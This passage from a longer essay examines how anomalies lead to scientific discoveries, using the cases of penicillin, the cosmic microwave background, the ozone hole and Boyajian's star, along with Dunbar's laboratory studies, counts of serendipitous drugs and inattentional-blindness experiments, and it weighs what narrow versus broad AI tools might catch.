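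Fleming partly recognized penicillin's significance. He wrote that it might work as an antiseptic that doctors could apply to infected areas or inject into them. It stopped staphylococci even when diluted 800 times, and a large dose did a rabbit no more harm than plain broth. But the use he demonstrated at length was isolating *B. influenzae*, a microbe then associated with influenza, in the laboratory. Penicillin makes this easier by killing many of the bacteria that crowd it out. He tried this on throat swabs from 25 nurses and put it in the paper's title. Sykes, in *Penicillin*, remarks that a bacteriology student who saw that title today might well skip the article.

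Penicillin nearly went undeveloped after Fleming discovered it. It lost most of its strength within two weeks at room temperature, and neither he nor his assistants could purify it. In 1930 and 1931 Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, used it to cure eye infections in three babies and a miner, but he published nothing. In 1939 Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford started from Fleming's paper and a sample of his mould. They worked out how to extract and dry the substance, measured its purity, and tested it on animals and then on patients. An American government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, helped turn it into a drug that factories could make. No one person had all the knowledge of biochemistry, pharmacology and engineering that this required. The people involved had it between them, but more than ten years passed before the right ones started work.

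### The cosmic microwave background

Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. In 1964 they began using a 20-foot horn-shaped antenna that the company had built for satellite experiments. They wanted to measure radio waves from our galaxy, including any from a possible faint halo around it.

Radio astronomers express noise as the temperature of an object that would emit it. In *Two astronomical discoveries*, Wilson recalls that he and Penzias expected about 2.3 kelvins from the atmosphere and 1 from the antenna's walls. They first measured about 7.5 kelvins, and later estimated the unexplained part at 3.5.

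Noticing this required an unusual instrument. Radio astronomers normally point at a source, then at empty sky beside it, and subtract the second reading from the first. This removes any signal that is the same in every direction. Penzias had built a reference source cooled by liquid helium. The two men knew its temperature accurately, so they could measure the sky's total brightness. The horn also picked up very little heat from the ground. An ordinary radio telescope would have picked up far more, according to Physics Today's *And to Penzias and Wilson for 3 K cosmic background* (1978).

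Engineers at Bell Laboratories had measured the excess earlier. In 1961 Edward Ohm added up the noise from every part of a similar system and got 18.9 kelvins, but he consistently measured 22.2. The difference was within the uncertainty of his sum, so he did not consider it significant. Another group had made its total match the measurement by assigning extra noise to the antenna and the amplifier. Penzias and Wilson could not dismiss the excess so easily, because their antenna was warmer than the helium reference when it should have been colder. A small error in the sum could not explain that.

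Penzias and Wilson spent most of a year ruling out error. They checked how the signal changed as the antenna tipped towards the horizon, and found that the atmosphere contributed as much noise as they had expected. They scanned the horizon for interference from New York City. The Milky Way and other known radio sources were too faint at that wavelength. They considered charged particles left by a nuclear explosion high above the Pacific in 1962, but the noise stayed the same as the particles thinned out over the year. They removed a pair of pigeons and their droppings from the horn and taped over its joints, which made only a minor difference. These checks used detailed knowledge of antennas, receivers and the radio sky. Wilson credits some of his troubleshooting skill to repairing radios and televisions when he was at school.

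Penzias and Wilson still didn't know what the noise was when Penzias telephoned the radio astronomer Bernard Burke about something else, and Burke asked how the halo experiment was going. Burke had heard from a friend, Ken Turner, about a talk in which the Princeton physicist James Peebles calculated that a hot big bang would have left microwave radiation behind. Burke suggested calling Robert Dicke, whose Princeton group was already building an instrument to look for this radiation. Dicke and his colleagues visited, agreed that the measurement was probably correct, and explained it in *Cosmic Black-Body Radiation* (1965), which appeared alongside Penzias and Wilson's own letter.

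So Penzias and Wilson noticed the radiation but needed others, who had not yet measured it, to explain what it meant. Wilson admits that he and Penzias did not take the cosmology very seriously at first. He liked the rival steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning, and wanted to report the result as a simple measurement that might still hold if the big bang explanation failed. He realized how seriously others took the cosmology when his father brought him the New York Times with the antenna on its front page.

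The case supports the argument for breadth, because the facts needed to interpret the noise had been in print for years. In 1948 the physicists Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted leftover radiation at about 5 kelvins. In 1941 Andrew McKellar had worked out from starlight passing through interstellar gas that molecules of cyanogen, a compound of carbon and nitrogen, were at 2.3 kelvins. People who studied such molecules knew his figure well. *Discovery of the CMB* quotes a standard textbook of 1950, which gave the number but said it had "a very restricted meaning". Within about a year of the 1965 announcement, three groups independently realized that the temperature of these molecules was a measurement of the cosmic background.

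A reader who knew both subjects might have made the connection in 1950. But McKellar's number did not look like an anomaly, because it seemed to agree with an existing theory about the total energy of starlight in space. The agreement was a coincidence. The molecules absorb at a wavelength of 2.64 millimetres, where the theory predicts a temperature of only about a hundred-millionth of a kelvin. Someone had to redo the calculation for that wavelength to see the puzzle, so reading widely would not have been enough. The missing knowledge also lay within physics and astronomy, and two phone calls supplied it once somebody asked.

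### The Antarctic ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, was thinning sharply each spring over their station at Halley Bay. NASA had been measuring ozone from satellites for years but did not report the loss first. The popular explanation, an obvious warning about automated science, is largely wrong. According to that account, NASA's software treated the low readings as errors and threw them away.

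The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace its origin. IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) contains the reply he got from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters blamed a colleague who had given an incorrect answer in a television interview. The software kept readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, but flagged them as possibly wrong. Nobody had reliably measured ozone that low before 1983. When the team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, it noticed a sudden rise in flags.

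The team then suspected the ageing instrument, as careful specialists should, and compared the satellite's readings with those of the ground station at the South Pole, which reported a normal 300 units. The station's operators had been using the wrong wavelengths and later withdrew the figures, but for some months the best available check indicated that the satellite was wrong. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days, and that further data from the South Pole in October 1984 confirmed the satellite's readings. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August.

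Farman remembered this differently, saying in an oral history that the system had flagged something like 70% of that October's data and that nobody at NASA was looking. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt had often told the popular version himself before he checked it. He concludes in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) that the delay came from poor communication between separate groups of researchers. The conference summary is good evidence that NASA had noticed the low values before Farman's paper appeared, but the claim that it noticed within hours depends on the word of the team, which had a reputation to defend.

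Software did affect the case in another way, because the program could not reliably process ozone totals far below 200 units. It calculated total ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard patterns of how ozone varies with height, and these covered totals from 200 to 650 units. The scientists had to invent patterns for lower totals before they could draw a usable map.

Expectations made the readings harder to believe. Chemists had already warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. But they expected the first losses at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, with total ozone falling by only about 1% per decade. A large, sudden drop over Antarctica looked more like a broken instrument than the effect they had predicted. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a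 conference in 1984, but they attracted little notice.

In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) describes what may have been an earlier missed opportunity. In 1978, as a junior programmer on NASA's ozone team, he plotted where the software had failed to process satellite data from 1970 and 1971. The failures caused by implausibly low ozone values clustered over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the map for most of an hour without resolving the matter. He now considers the cluster an early sign of ozone loss, but this is uncertain because his account rests on memory and the Halley record shows a steady decline only from the late 1970s.

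Halley's advantage was its long record, which began in 1956. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* recounts how Shanklin, a young physicist working through a backlog of handwritten readings, compared recent values with older ones for a public open day. He expected no change and hoped to reassure people about spray cans and Concorde. He found a decline, but at first he thought it was peculiar to Antarctica and only of scientific interest. He had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm values of about 200 units, but the letter went to a site that handled balloons and rockets, and there is no record that it reached the satellite team.

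More general understanding would have helped little here. People on both sides knew about CFCs, as did anyone who followed the news, so it was not hard to see why a real decline might matter. NASA lacked a correct reading from the ground, and Halley's data were not in the international archive. A general AI system with access only to the archive would have had the same false figure from the South Pole.

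It is also doubtful how much depended on the British group. NASA's scientists showed their map in Prague only three months after the British paper, using data they already had. This short gap casts doubt on an estimate, cited by UKRI, that without the British discovery the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs, would have come five to ten years later. It also fits the view that powerful instruments make many such discoveries likely, whoever notices first.

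### Boyajian's star

NASA's Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of more than 150,000 stars between 2009 and 2013 to detect the small, regular dips that occur when a planet passes in front of its star. Computer programs did the main search, and volunteers in a project called Planet Hunters also looked at graphs of each star's brightness, 30 days at a time.

In the first few months of data, volunteers picked out a star that had faded by 0.5% for four days. Boyajian, LaCourse and colleagues (2015), in *Planet Hunters X. KIC 8462852*, report that the volunteers called the event "bizarre" and a "giant transit". They kept discussing the star on the project's forum as new data arrived. The star later faded by about 15% and then by more than 20%, at irregular intervals. A planet the size of Jupiter would block only about 1% of the light of a star like the sun.

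The volunteers' main contribution was to notice the anomaly, which they did without professional training in astronomy. They knew roughly what a planet's dip in starlight looks like and could see that this was different. They also had a place to write about it, which a program that only returns planet candidates does not provide. It took specialists to rule out error by checking the raw images for instrument faults and examining the star with other telescopes. The star itself turned out to be ordinary. Boyajian and colleagues considered several explanations and favoured a swarm of fragments from a broken-up comet or similar body.

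A simple program could also have found the star, at least once its deepest dips were in the data. *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. IV* (2015) describes how the astronomers later searched about 100,000 Kepler stars for any that had faded by more than 10% for at least an hour and a half. The search returned over 1,000 objects, and people who inspected them found that all except this star were pairs of stars eclipsing each other or stars with large dark spots. But the researchers chose this filter after they knew what they were looking for, and its threshold was 20 times the depth of the dip that the volunteers first noticed. *A Systematic Search for Main-Sequence Dipper Stars Using the Zwicky Transient Facility* (2025) reports a search of another survey for stars of the same type.

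Judging the star's significance has been much harder. Broad imagination produced the most exciting interpretation, one group of astronomers' suggestion that the dips were consistent with a swarm of enormous artificial structures. *Astronomical Anomalies* (2023) describes how hundreds of news outlets exaggerated this idea while hardly mentioning dust. Specialized measurements later made artificial structures unlikely by showing that the star dims more in blue light than in red, which points to fine dust. The source of the dust is still unclear.

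Madurga-Favieres, Strøm and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for a giant companion orbiting Tabby's star*, found a smooth, symmetrical dip of 1.1% that another space telescope, TESS, had recorded in September 2019. Nobody had reported it, although the star was one of the most discussed in the sky and the dip was twice as deep as the one that started the investigation. They call the find serendipitous. The object that caused the dip may be a giant planet or a brown dwarf, a body between a planet and a star in mass, and its gravity could send comets towards the star. The evidence for its mass is still weak, and its apparent size is puzzling. Zhu and Liu (2026), in *The anomalously large transiting planet around Boyajian's star*, suggest that it is a smaller planet with a ring, though the data favour the ring only slightly. Socas-Navarro (2026), in *Revisiting orbital recurrence in the dimmings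 of Boyajian's star (KIC 8462852)*, considers whether the irregular dips are the same fragments returning on their orbit. More than ten years after the volunteers' discovery became public, no explanation is generally accepted.

### Accidents that may not have happened

Some of the best-known stories of accidental discovery have little evidence behind them. Besides Fleming's, Dattani examines the stories of Wilhelm Röntgen and Louis Pasteur. Röntgen is supposed to have discovered X-rays when he noticed a screen glowing across a dark room, but his notes were burned after his death, so nobody can check the story. Pasteur is supposed to have found a vaccine for chicken cholera by using a stale broth. Historians who read his private notebooks found that his assistant, Émile Roux, did the key experiments deliberately while Pasteur was away.

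The evidence against these stories varies in strength. The notebooks contradict Pasteur's story, whereas the loss of Röntgen's notes only leaves his unsupported. If Hare was right about penicillin, its discovery involved more luck than the popular version suggests. Dattani also expects some stories of accidental discovery to hold up when checked, particularly in medicine. Researchers were testing sildenafil (Viagra) for chest pain when they noticed that it caused erections. Drug trials are well suited to such discoveries because doctors routinely ask patients about side effects unrelated to the drug's purpose.

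The writer Niko McCarty, whose work Dattani describes, raises a different challenge. He looked into several famous accidents in biology, including green fluorescent protein, a jellyfish protein that biologists use to make parts of cells glow, and concluded that they came from systematic trial and error. He finds a method he calls "engineered serendipity" in the history of optogenetics, a technique for controlling nerve cells with light. The technique's inventors wrote down exactly what they needed and then listed every way they could imagine of getting it.

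Optogenetics was not serendipity by Walpole's definition, since its inventors knew what they were looking for. But it shows another way a finding in one field can become useful in another. The protein that made optogenetics practical came from a green alga, which uses it to steer by light. No algae researcher had to realize that the protein would be useful in brain research, because neuroscientists came looking for something like it. Florey and Chain came to penicillin the same way. They were looking for antibacterial substances to study when they took up a ten-year-old paper on it.

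This helps the case for narrow tools. If people with a need can search other people's results, the person or program that first records an oddity does not have to understand its value, as long as others can find the record. A specialized program could then test each candidate on the list. Broad knowledge still matters for making the list, since someone has to think of looking in algae. The method also depends on someone already having the need, so it would not find a use that no one yet wanted.

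### Missing cases and unreliable memories

Most of the discoverers in these histories were specialists, but breadth may still matter. Suppose 1,000 researchers each come across a significant anomaly, and 900 of them are narrow specialists while 100 have unusually broad knowledge. If 5% of the specialists and 20% of the broad researchers make the discovery, specialists will make 45 discoveries and broad researchers will make 20. Specialists would then account for more than two thirds of the discoveries, even though breadth made a researcher four times as likely to succeed. To see that advantage, historians would also need to know about the 935 researchers who missed their chance, and who usually leave no record.

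The few missed anomalies that historians know about are unusual because someone else later made them famous. People remember Ohm's extra 3.3 kelvins because Penzias and Wilson explained them, and Kleespies told the story of his map because of the ozone hole. If nobody had found the cosmic background, Ohm's figure would still look like an ordinary measurement error. Some unexplained discrepancies in old papers may also reflect real effects, but most are probably errors.

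Discoverers also tell their stories after they know how things turned out. Fleming first said in 1945 that the mould had blown in through a window, although colleagues said the window was seldom open. In one 1946 speech he said he did not know where the spore had come from, and in another that year he said it had come through the window. He had warned in 1944 that after fifteen years it was hard to say what he had been thinking. Wilson's account is more dependable on the measurements, which the 1965 papers and the original chart recordings support, than on what he thought the noise might be, which the charts could not record.

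This matters most for judging significance, which the argument about general understanding depends on. A notebook may show when a researcher repeated an experiment, but it rarely shows why one odd result seemed worth following and another did not. Once the answer is known, the connection looks obvious, and it is easy to credit the discoverer with more foresight than anyone had at the time. Records made while the outcome was still uncertain are better evidence, but they would have to include the odd results that came to nothing.

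## Field studies and counts: how often research turns on the unexpected

In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded laboratory meetings before anyone knew which projects would succeed. In *How scientists think*, Dunbar explains that he approached six well-known biologists at an American university and spent a year in four of their laboratories. At each weekly meeting, one member presented recent results and the others questioned them. Dunbar also interviewed the presenter before and after the meeting, but he relied mainly on the recordings because the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed. In one laboratory, two of the four projects he followed led to discoveries, and he was taping the meeting at which one of the discoveries happened.

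### Surprises at laboratory meetings

Dunbar and a graduate student classified every result from four meetings of that laboratory. They called a result unexpected if the scientist had predicted something else or expressed surprise. The meetings covered six experiments with 70 conditions in all. Of the 70 results, 22 matched the prediction, 18 were unexpected, and 30 came from exploratory work in which nobody had made a prediction.

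The unexpected share is therefore 26% of all results, or 45% of those that someone had predicted. Dunbar chose this laboratory because it had produced many results of both kinds, so it may not be typical. He later wrote in *The Biology Of Physics* that over half of the findings in the four laboratories were unexpected. Times Higher Education reported that over half of the *experiments* gave unexpected results, which is a different measure. The experiments at the four meetings had about 12 conditions each. If each condition independently had a 26% chance of a surprise, 97% of such experiments would contain at least one.

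Dunbar counted results in the laboratories that differed from expectations, and such results need not be discoveries. A stray band on a gel counts as unexpected even if the sample had simply degraded. People often cite a 2005 chapter by Dunbar and his collaborator Jonathan Fugelsang for the claim that 30% to 50% of scientific discoveries are accidental, but the count alone can't establish that. We would also need to know how many unexpected results became discoveries and how many discoveries began without one.

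The scientists paid attention to surprises. Dunbar counted 176 exchanges about the 18 unexpected results and only 23 about the 22 expected ones. Twelve of the 18 led to new hypotheses. The scientists ignored a surprise mainly when it came early in a project and contradicted only a working assumption made to get the experiment going. Late in a project, they followed up all kinds of surprises.

This suggests that noticing is not the main difficulty in a good laboratory, but the coders could not have counted a surprise that everyone missed, because they had no reason to call a result unexpected if nobody had predicted a different one or remarked on it. An anomaly detector might have been most useful for the 30 exploratory results, since it could have compared them with earlier data even though the scientists had made no prediction.

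### How scientists explained the surprises

Dunbar and Fugelsang describe how researchers typically respond to an unexpected result. The researcher first suspects the method and tries to fix it, using explanations that have worked for similar experiments. If the surprise persists, the researcher looks for a more general explanation and asks others for help.

Mixing Memory's *Self-Perpetuating Paradigms* (2005), a blog post by a cognitive psychologist, quotes Dunbar's examples. After a single odd result, a scientist might recall that a colleague's gel had a similar band and try the same remedy. After a series of odd results, the scientists drew comparisons with other organisms and with work outside their laboratory. The post also describes a risk of starting with familiar explanations. A former fruit-fly researcher recalls that if red-eyed flies appeared in a white-eyed stock, the laboratory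 would assume that a stray fly had got in and throw the stock away. If that assumption was wrong the first time, anyone who reused it would repeat the error.

Dunbar also counted the analogies that scientists drew at 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. Of the 99 analogies, 40 were to the same organism, 57 were to another organism, and only two came from outside biology. The speakers used those two to explain a point to colleagues, not to form a hypothesis. For 31 of the 57 analogies to other organisms, the scientists had help from a narrow computer tool. They entered the sequence of a gene they did not understand, and the program searched a database for similar genes whose function was already known.

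The scarcity of distant analogies is some evidence against the need for general understanding, but it was observed in four successful laboratories working on biological problems. Researchers there mostly used analogies to explain results or plan experiments, which is different from seeing that a result would be useful in another field. Distant analogies might also have been useful even though they were rare, since specialists may not have known enough about other subjects to think of them.

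Colleagues supplied some of what an individual lacked. At one meeting at an HIV laboratory, a researcher drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and the others narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them.

### Four types of serendipity

How much a detector could help depends on what the researcher was looking for and what problem the discovery solved. Yaqub uses these two questions to distinguish four types of serendipity, which he names after Walpole, Merton, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

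| Type | Search | What the find solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | For a particular answer | A different problem | Eduard Buchner wanted to extract proteins from bacteria for immunization and found that yeast extract without any cells could still ferment sugar |
| Mertonian | For a particular answer | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Louis Daguerre put a failed photographic plate in a cabinet, where fumes from spilled mercury brought out the image |
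| Bushian | Without a particular problem in mind | An existing problem | A patient taking a new antihistamine for hives mentioned that the journey to the doctor no longer caused nausea |
| Stephanian | Without a particular problem in mind | A later problem | Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask that held together because of a dried film inside, and later used the idea to make safety glass for cars |

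Yaqub took many of his examples from Merton's papers and required only that they be plausible, so they don't show how common each type is.

In Mertonian cases, such as Goodyear's rubber, even a narrow predictor could register the success. In Walpolian cases, an anomaly detector could flag the odd result, but someone would have to know about the other problem that the result might solve. A program with data only on hives would have missed the patient's remark about travel sickness. Bushian cases also require someone to know about the other problem, though an anomaly detector could flag the observation if somebody recorded it.

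In Stephanian cases, the problem does not yet exist when the researcher makes the observation, so broad knowledge helps less. For example, Hans Christian Oersted saw a compass needle move near an electric current in 1820, about a decade before others used the effect in work that led to the telegraph. A detector could still help in such cases by saving the oddity in a searchable record.

Some surprises occur only because a laboratory is slightly untidy. Yaqub quotes the physicist Max Delbrück on experiments that exposed bacteria to ultraviolet light and measured how many survived. Two less careful workers discovered that daylight changes the survival rate because they sometimes left their plates or water bath near a window. Careful workers missed the effect because they always kept the plates in the same light. An automated laboratory that did the same would never produce this anomaly, so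 neither a detector nor a general model could find it in the results, though either might help if the laboratory varied its conditions on purpose.

### Who recognized the discovery?

Lithium illustrates Copeland's point that people can identify serendipity only afterwards. John Cade noticed that lithium made guinea pigs lethargic, but this became a serendipitous discovery in psychiatry only when the drug was found to work against mania. If the trial had failed, his observation would have remained a minor finding about guinea pigs.

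She also argues that serendipity usually emerges from a community. Albert Szent-Györgyi had isolated a substance he called hexuronic acid. Joseph Svirbely, who had worked on scurvy in a rival's laboratory, happened to join Szent-Györgyi's, and their tests showed that the substance was vitamin C. The discovery depended on both Szent-Györgyi's substance and Svirbely's knowledge of scurvy, so it makes little sense to ask which of them alone recognized it.

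The same difficulty arises with a machine. Suppose an AI detector flags a dead culture, a technician repeats the run, and a microbiologist suggests testing the protein as an antibiotic. People may say that the AI discovered the drug if it works and that the AI raised a false alarm if it fails, even though the detector did the same thing in both cases. A fair test would judge each of the four steps separately, using only what each person or program reported before anyone knew the outcome.

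Copeland's account supports the defenders of narrow tools, but the right people still have to meet. Svirbely's move was a lucky accident, and a system with broad knowledge might have suggested the connection without it. Someone would still need time to pursue the suggestion. Copeland cites interviews in which researchers and jazz musicians said they had seen promise in an unexpected find but dropped it because of other commitments.

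### Counting discoveries

In the most detailed count, *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012) searched three books and a paper for stories in which chance helped someone discover a drug. They compared the results with DrugBank, a database that listed 1,437 approved small-molecule drugs, 88 of them for cancer. They also counted derivatives, meaning chemically similar drugs for the same condition.

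| What counts as serendipitous | All drugs | Cancer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered after an incident in the laboratory | 31 (2.2%) | 5 (5.7%) |
| Also including new uses noticed in patients | 84 (5.8%) | 13 (14.8%) |
| Also including derivatives | 347 (24.1%) | 31 (35.2%) |

The share of all drugs rises about elevenfold from the first row to the last. Including derivatives (penicillin alone has 21 in the count) makes sense for estimating what would be missing without the original accident. It makes less sense for estimating how often chemists discover drugs by chance, since they developed many derivatives deliberately from a drug they already knew.

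Applying Walpole's condition makes the figures even less certain. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues say that all the discoveries made in patients were "pseudoserendipitous", like Goodyear's. Excluding them would leave at most 2.2% of drugs. But the excluded drugs would include sildenafil, the failed chest-pain treatment, which Yaqub classes as Walpolian.

The count could be too high, because one of the books and the paper are specifically about lucky discoveries, and some of their stories may not match the original records. It could also be too low since, as the researchers point out, scientists don't report every accident.

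Ross and colleagues cite two other counts. In one, scientists credited serendipity in 8.3% of their commentaries on highly cited papers. In the other, a 2016 survey of over 3,000 researchers, the rate was 17%. That second figure is close to the one in six in *Predictable serendipity*, although that study counted major discoveries. Ross and colleagues also give 33% for the drug study, but the study itself reports 24.1% for all drugs and 35.2% for cancer drugs.

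All these figures depend on what scientists choose to report. Yaqub notes that published papers usually leave out dead ends and accidents, and that some researchers fear an accident will make their work look less impressive. Comparing a grant's results with its original proposal is also an unreliable way to identify surprises. Applicants write what they think will win the money, so a result outside the proposal may not have surprised them. Funders' aims can also be so general that almost any result fits them.

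To estimate what a world with only narrow AI would lose, we would need to know what share of these discoveries specialists using narrow tools would miss, and what share of the missed discoveries someone would make later anyway. Nobody has measured either share. If both were half, the loss would be about 21 of the 1,437 drugs, or about 87 if losing a drug also meant losing its derivatives. The first share depends on how much the discoverers needed to know about other fields, which none of these counts recorded.

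## Experiments on people: how a task hides the unexpected

Dunbar's recordings of laboratory meetings could not reveal a surprise that everyone in the room had missed. Psychologists can study such misses by showing people something odd and asking afterwards whether they noticed it. In the best-known experiment, from 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed people a video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. About halfway through, a person in a gorilla suit walks into the game, thumps their chest and walks off. In a typical version, 42% of viewers reported the gorilla, according to *Attention-Setting and Human Mental Function*, although nearly everyone notices it when they have nothing to count.

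Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible while attending to something else. General understanding was not enough to make every viewer notice the gorilla. Those who missed it knew what gorillas look like and that gorillas do not belong in a basketball game.

People can miss even things that bear on their task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which participants looked at a photograph of a road for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive there. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, and over half missed an adult or child standing beside it. An object's speed also affects whether people notice it. The Association of American Universities reports that a research team repeated the gorilla experiment under new conditions with more than 1,500 people and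 found that people busy with a task are quite good at noticing unexpected objects that move fast. They are worse at noticing the same objects moving slowly, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

### A gorilla in a dataset

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether something similar happens when people analyse data. They gave students two files, one for men and one for women, that supposedly listed the body mass index (BMI) of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. They had made up the numbers so that a plot of steps against BMI shows a gorilla waving.

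One group of students had three hypotheses to test: that men and women differ in their average number of steps, that women with a higher BMI take fewer steps, and that men with a higher BMI take more. The researchers also asked this group whether it could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only what it concluded from the dataset.

Nine of the 14 students without set hypotheses found the gorilla (64%), compared with 5 of the 19 with hypotheses (26%). Yanai and Lercher describe the first group as almost five times more likely to find it, but their figure of 4.8 is an odds ratio, which compares odds of 9 to 5 with odds of 5 to 14. The first group's success rate was about 2.4 times the second's.

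The evidence is also thin. Yanai and Lercher report P = 0.034 from a one-sided test. If one of the nine successful students had missed the gorilla, P would have been 0.076. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalysed the counts in *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* (Bayesian Spectacles) and found them about six times as probable if hypotheses hinder students as they are if hypotheses make no difference. Someone who began with even odds should end up about 86% confident of the effect. They think the effect is plausible but could be anything from tiny to massive.

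Most of the students with hypotheses who missed the gorilla never plotted the data, because a computer can calculate averages and correlations without a plot. The experiment therefore shows how an assignment can make a useful step seem unnecessary. This is a different problem from the one in the basketball video, where viewers looked at the gorilla and failed to see it.

Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021), in *Jurassic Mark*, tested whether people notice a picture that is already on the screen. They showed participants scatterplots in quick succession and asked them to judge the slant of a pattern of blue crosses. In two of the plots, green circles formed a dinosaur. With one second per plot, 14 of 15 participants missed it, and with 2.5 seconds, 11 of 18 did. Another group saw the same plots but only had to watch for "anything unusual". Only 5 of 20 missed the dinosaur at the faster speed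 and 2 of 19 at the slower one.

Looking for anything unusual also produced false alarms. The researchers asked everyone whether they had seen a gorilla, though no plot contained one. Of the 17 people who reported the dinosaur in the slower version of the open-ended task, five said they had also seen a gorilla. A researcher who looks for oddities will therefore have more errors to rule out.

### Is a gorilla a discovery?

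In *The data-hypothesis relationship* (2021), Felin, Koenderink and colleagues doubt that the students' gorilla has much to do with science. They argue that a student of public health has no more professional interest in a gorilla-shaped plot than a meteorologist has in a gorilla-shaped cloud. Unlike a gorilla, which everyone can recognize, a discovery is something nobody has yet learned to recognize. They also compare the experiment to a magician's trick, because the researchers hid something, distracted the students and then revealed what they had missed.

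Their broader objection is that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis, because choosing what to measure, or which two columns to plot, already involves a guess about what might matter. Their example is gravitational waves, ripples in space that physicists detected in 2015. The physicists had data to explore only because theory had predicted the waves, which led them to build extremely sensitive detectors. They then searched the data for patterns the theory predicted.

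Yanai and Lercher replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021) that the gorilla was only a way to register whether students had plotted the data. They wanted to know whether hypotheses distract people, so the distraction was not a flaw. They also distinguish a hypothesis, an idea someone sets out to test, from the background knowledge a researcher brings to any data. They agree that nobody can recognize the unexpected without such knowledge, and had said so in their original article. In their view, Felin and colleagues used the word "hypothesis" too broadly, to cover every expectation.

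The two sides also disagree about a real discovery. The physiologist Denis Noble, one of Felin's co-authors, worked with a team that found an odd electric current in heart cells, nicknamed the "funny" current. Yanai and Lercher present it as a surprise that came from the data, not from the idea under test. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *Data bias*, answer that the team was extending a 1975 model of heart rhythm to the heart's natural pacemaker. The current behaved almost exactly as the model predicted, except that it failed to reverse direction when the voltage across the cell membrane became more negative. Many other currents behave this way, so the result was strange only to someone who had the model in mind.

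Felin and colleagues are more convincing about the heart current, and the case fits Kuhn's view that anomalies stand out against precise expectations. But the case doesn't undermine the experiment, because the model of heart rhythm made a prediction about the thing that turned out to be odd, while the three hypotheses about steps and BMI implied nothing about the shape of a plot. A hypothesis can make researchers more alert to results that contradict it and less likely to look at anything else.

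Their claim that the gorilla was irrelevant is too strong. Measurements of real people would not form a gorilla, so a student who saw it should have realized that somebody had made up the numbers and that the three tests were meaningless. The gorilla is an anomaly by the definitions used here, but not a significant one, because bad data explains it.

Their objection does hold for judging an anomaly's significance. A student who plots the data sees at once that the shape is a gorilla, whereas Penzias and Wilson still did not know what their noise was after months of checks. Because the experimenter plants an anomaly that is easy to identify, the results cannot show whether broad knowledge helps people judge how important an anomaly is. Yanai and Lercher themselves say that finding their gorilla took only some idea of what primates look like, while recognizing a surprising pattern at the edge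 of a field takes a deep understanding of that field.

One of their own projects is closer to real research. A team that included one of them collected data to see whether a tumour's mix of cell types changes as it grows. The team found little evidence of change but saw signs of an unusual and poorly understood cell state, so it gathered more data to check that the state was real and to work out what it might do in the tumour. No experiment with planted animals includes those later steps. Boger and colleagues suggest improving such experiments modestly by hiding an oddity of meaning instead of shape, such as records in which a child is older than its parent. Participants would then have to understand the data to notice that anything was wrong.

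### Radiologists and a gorilla in the lung

Students and online volunteers may be easy to distract because the tasks are new to them. Drew, Võ and Wolfe therefore tested experts on familiar work in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of five patients for lung nodules, which are small white spots that may be cancer. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray images of successive slices of the body, which the radiologist scrolls through. In the last patient's stack of 239 images, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five consecutive images.

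Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it. When the researchers showed them the image again, all of them saw the gorilla, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*.

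The researchers repeated the test with 25 adults who had no medical training, and all of them missed the gorilla. Expertise might give some protection, perhaps because searching for nodules takes less of an expert's attention. But only four people in the two groups noticed the gorilla, and if training made no difference, there would still be about a 5% chance that all four were radiologists. Hughes (2013) points out in *When Experts Go Blind* that the difference was much clearer on the assigned task, where the radiologists found 55% of the nodules and the untrained group found 12%.

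Hughes argues that radiologists are useful because of their narrow focus, and that a doctor who had looked more broadly might have missed some cancers. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how many nodules radiologists find with and without instructions to look for other things.

The problem may also be smaller than the gorilla result suggests, because the gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright. Boger and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who tracked black shapes and ignored white ones were far more likely to notice an unexpected black shape than a white one. Radiologists looking for white spots might likewise have noticed an unexpected object more often if it had resembled a nodule.

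However, radiologists also miss medical abnormalities. Hughes mentions a study of chest X-rays in which about 60% of radiologists failed to notice that a patient was missing a collarbone. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews five papers on radiology, some of which used findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. It adds that noticing one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to notice others in the same image.

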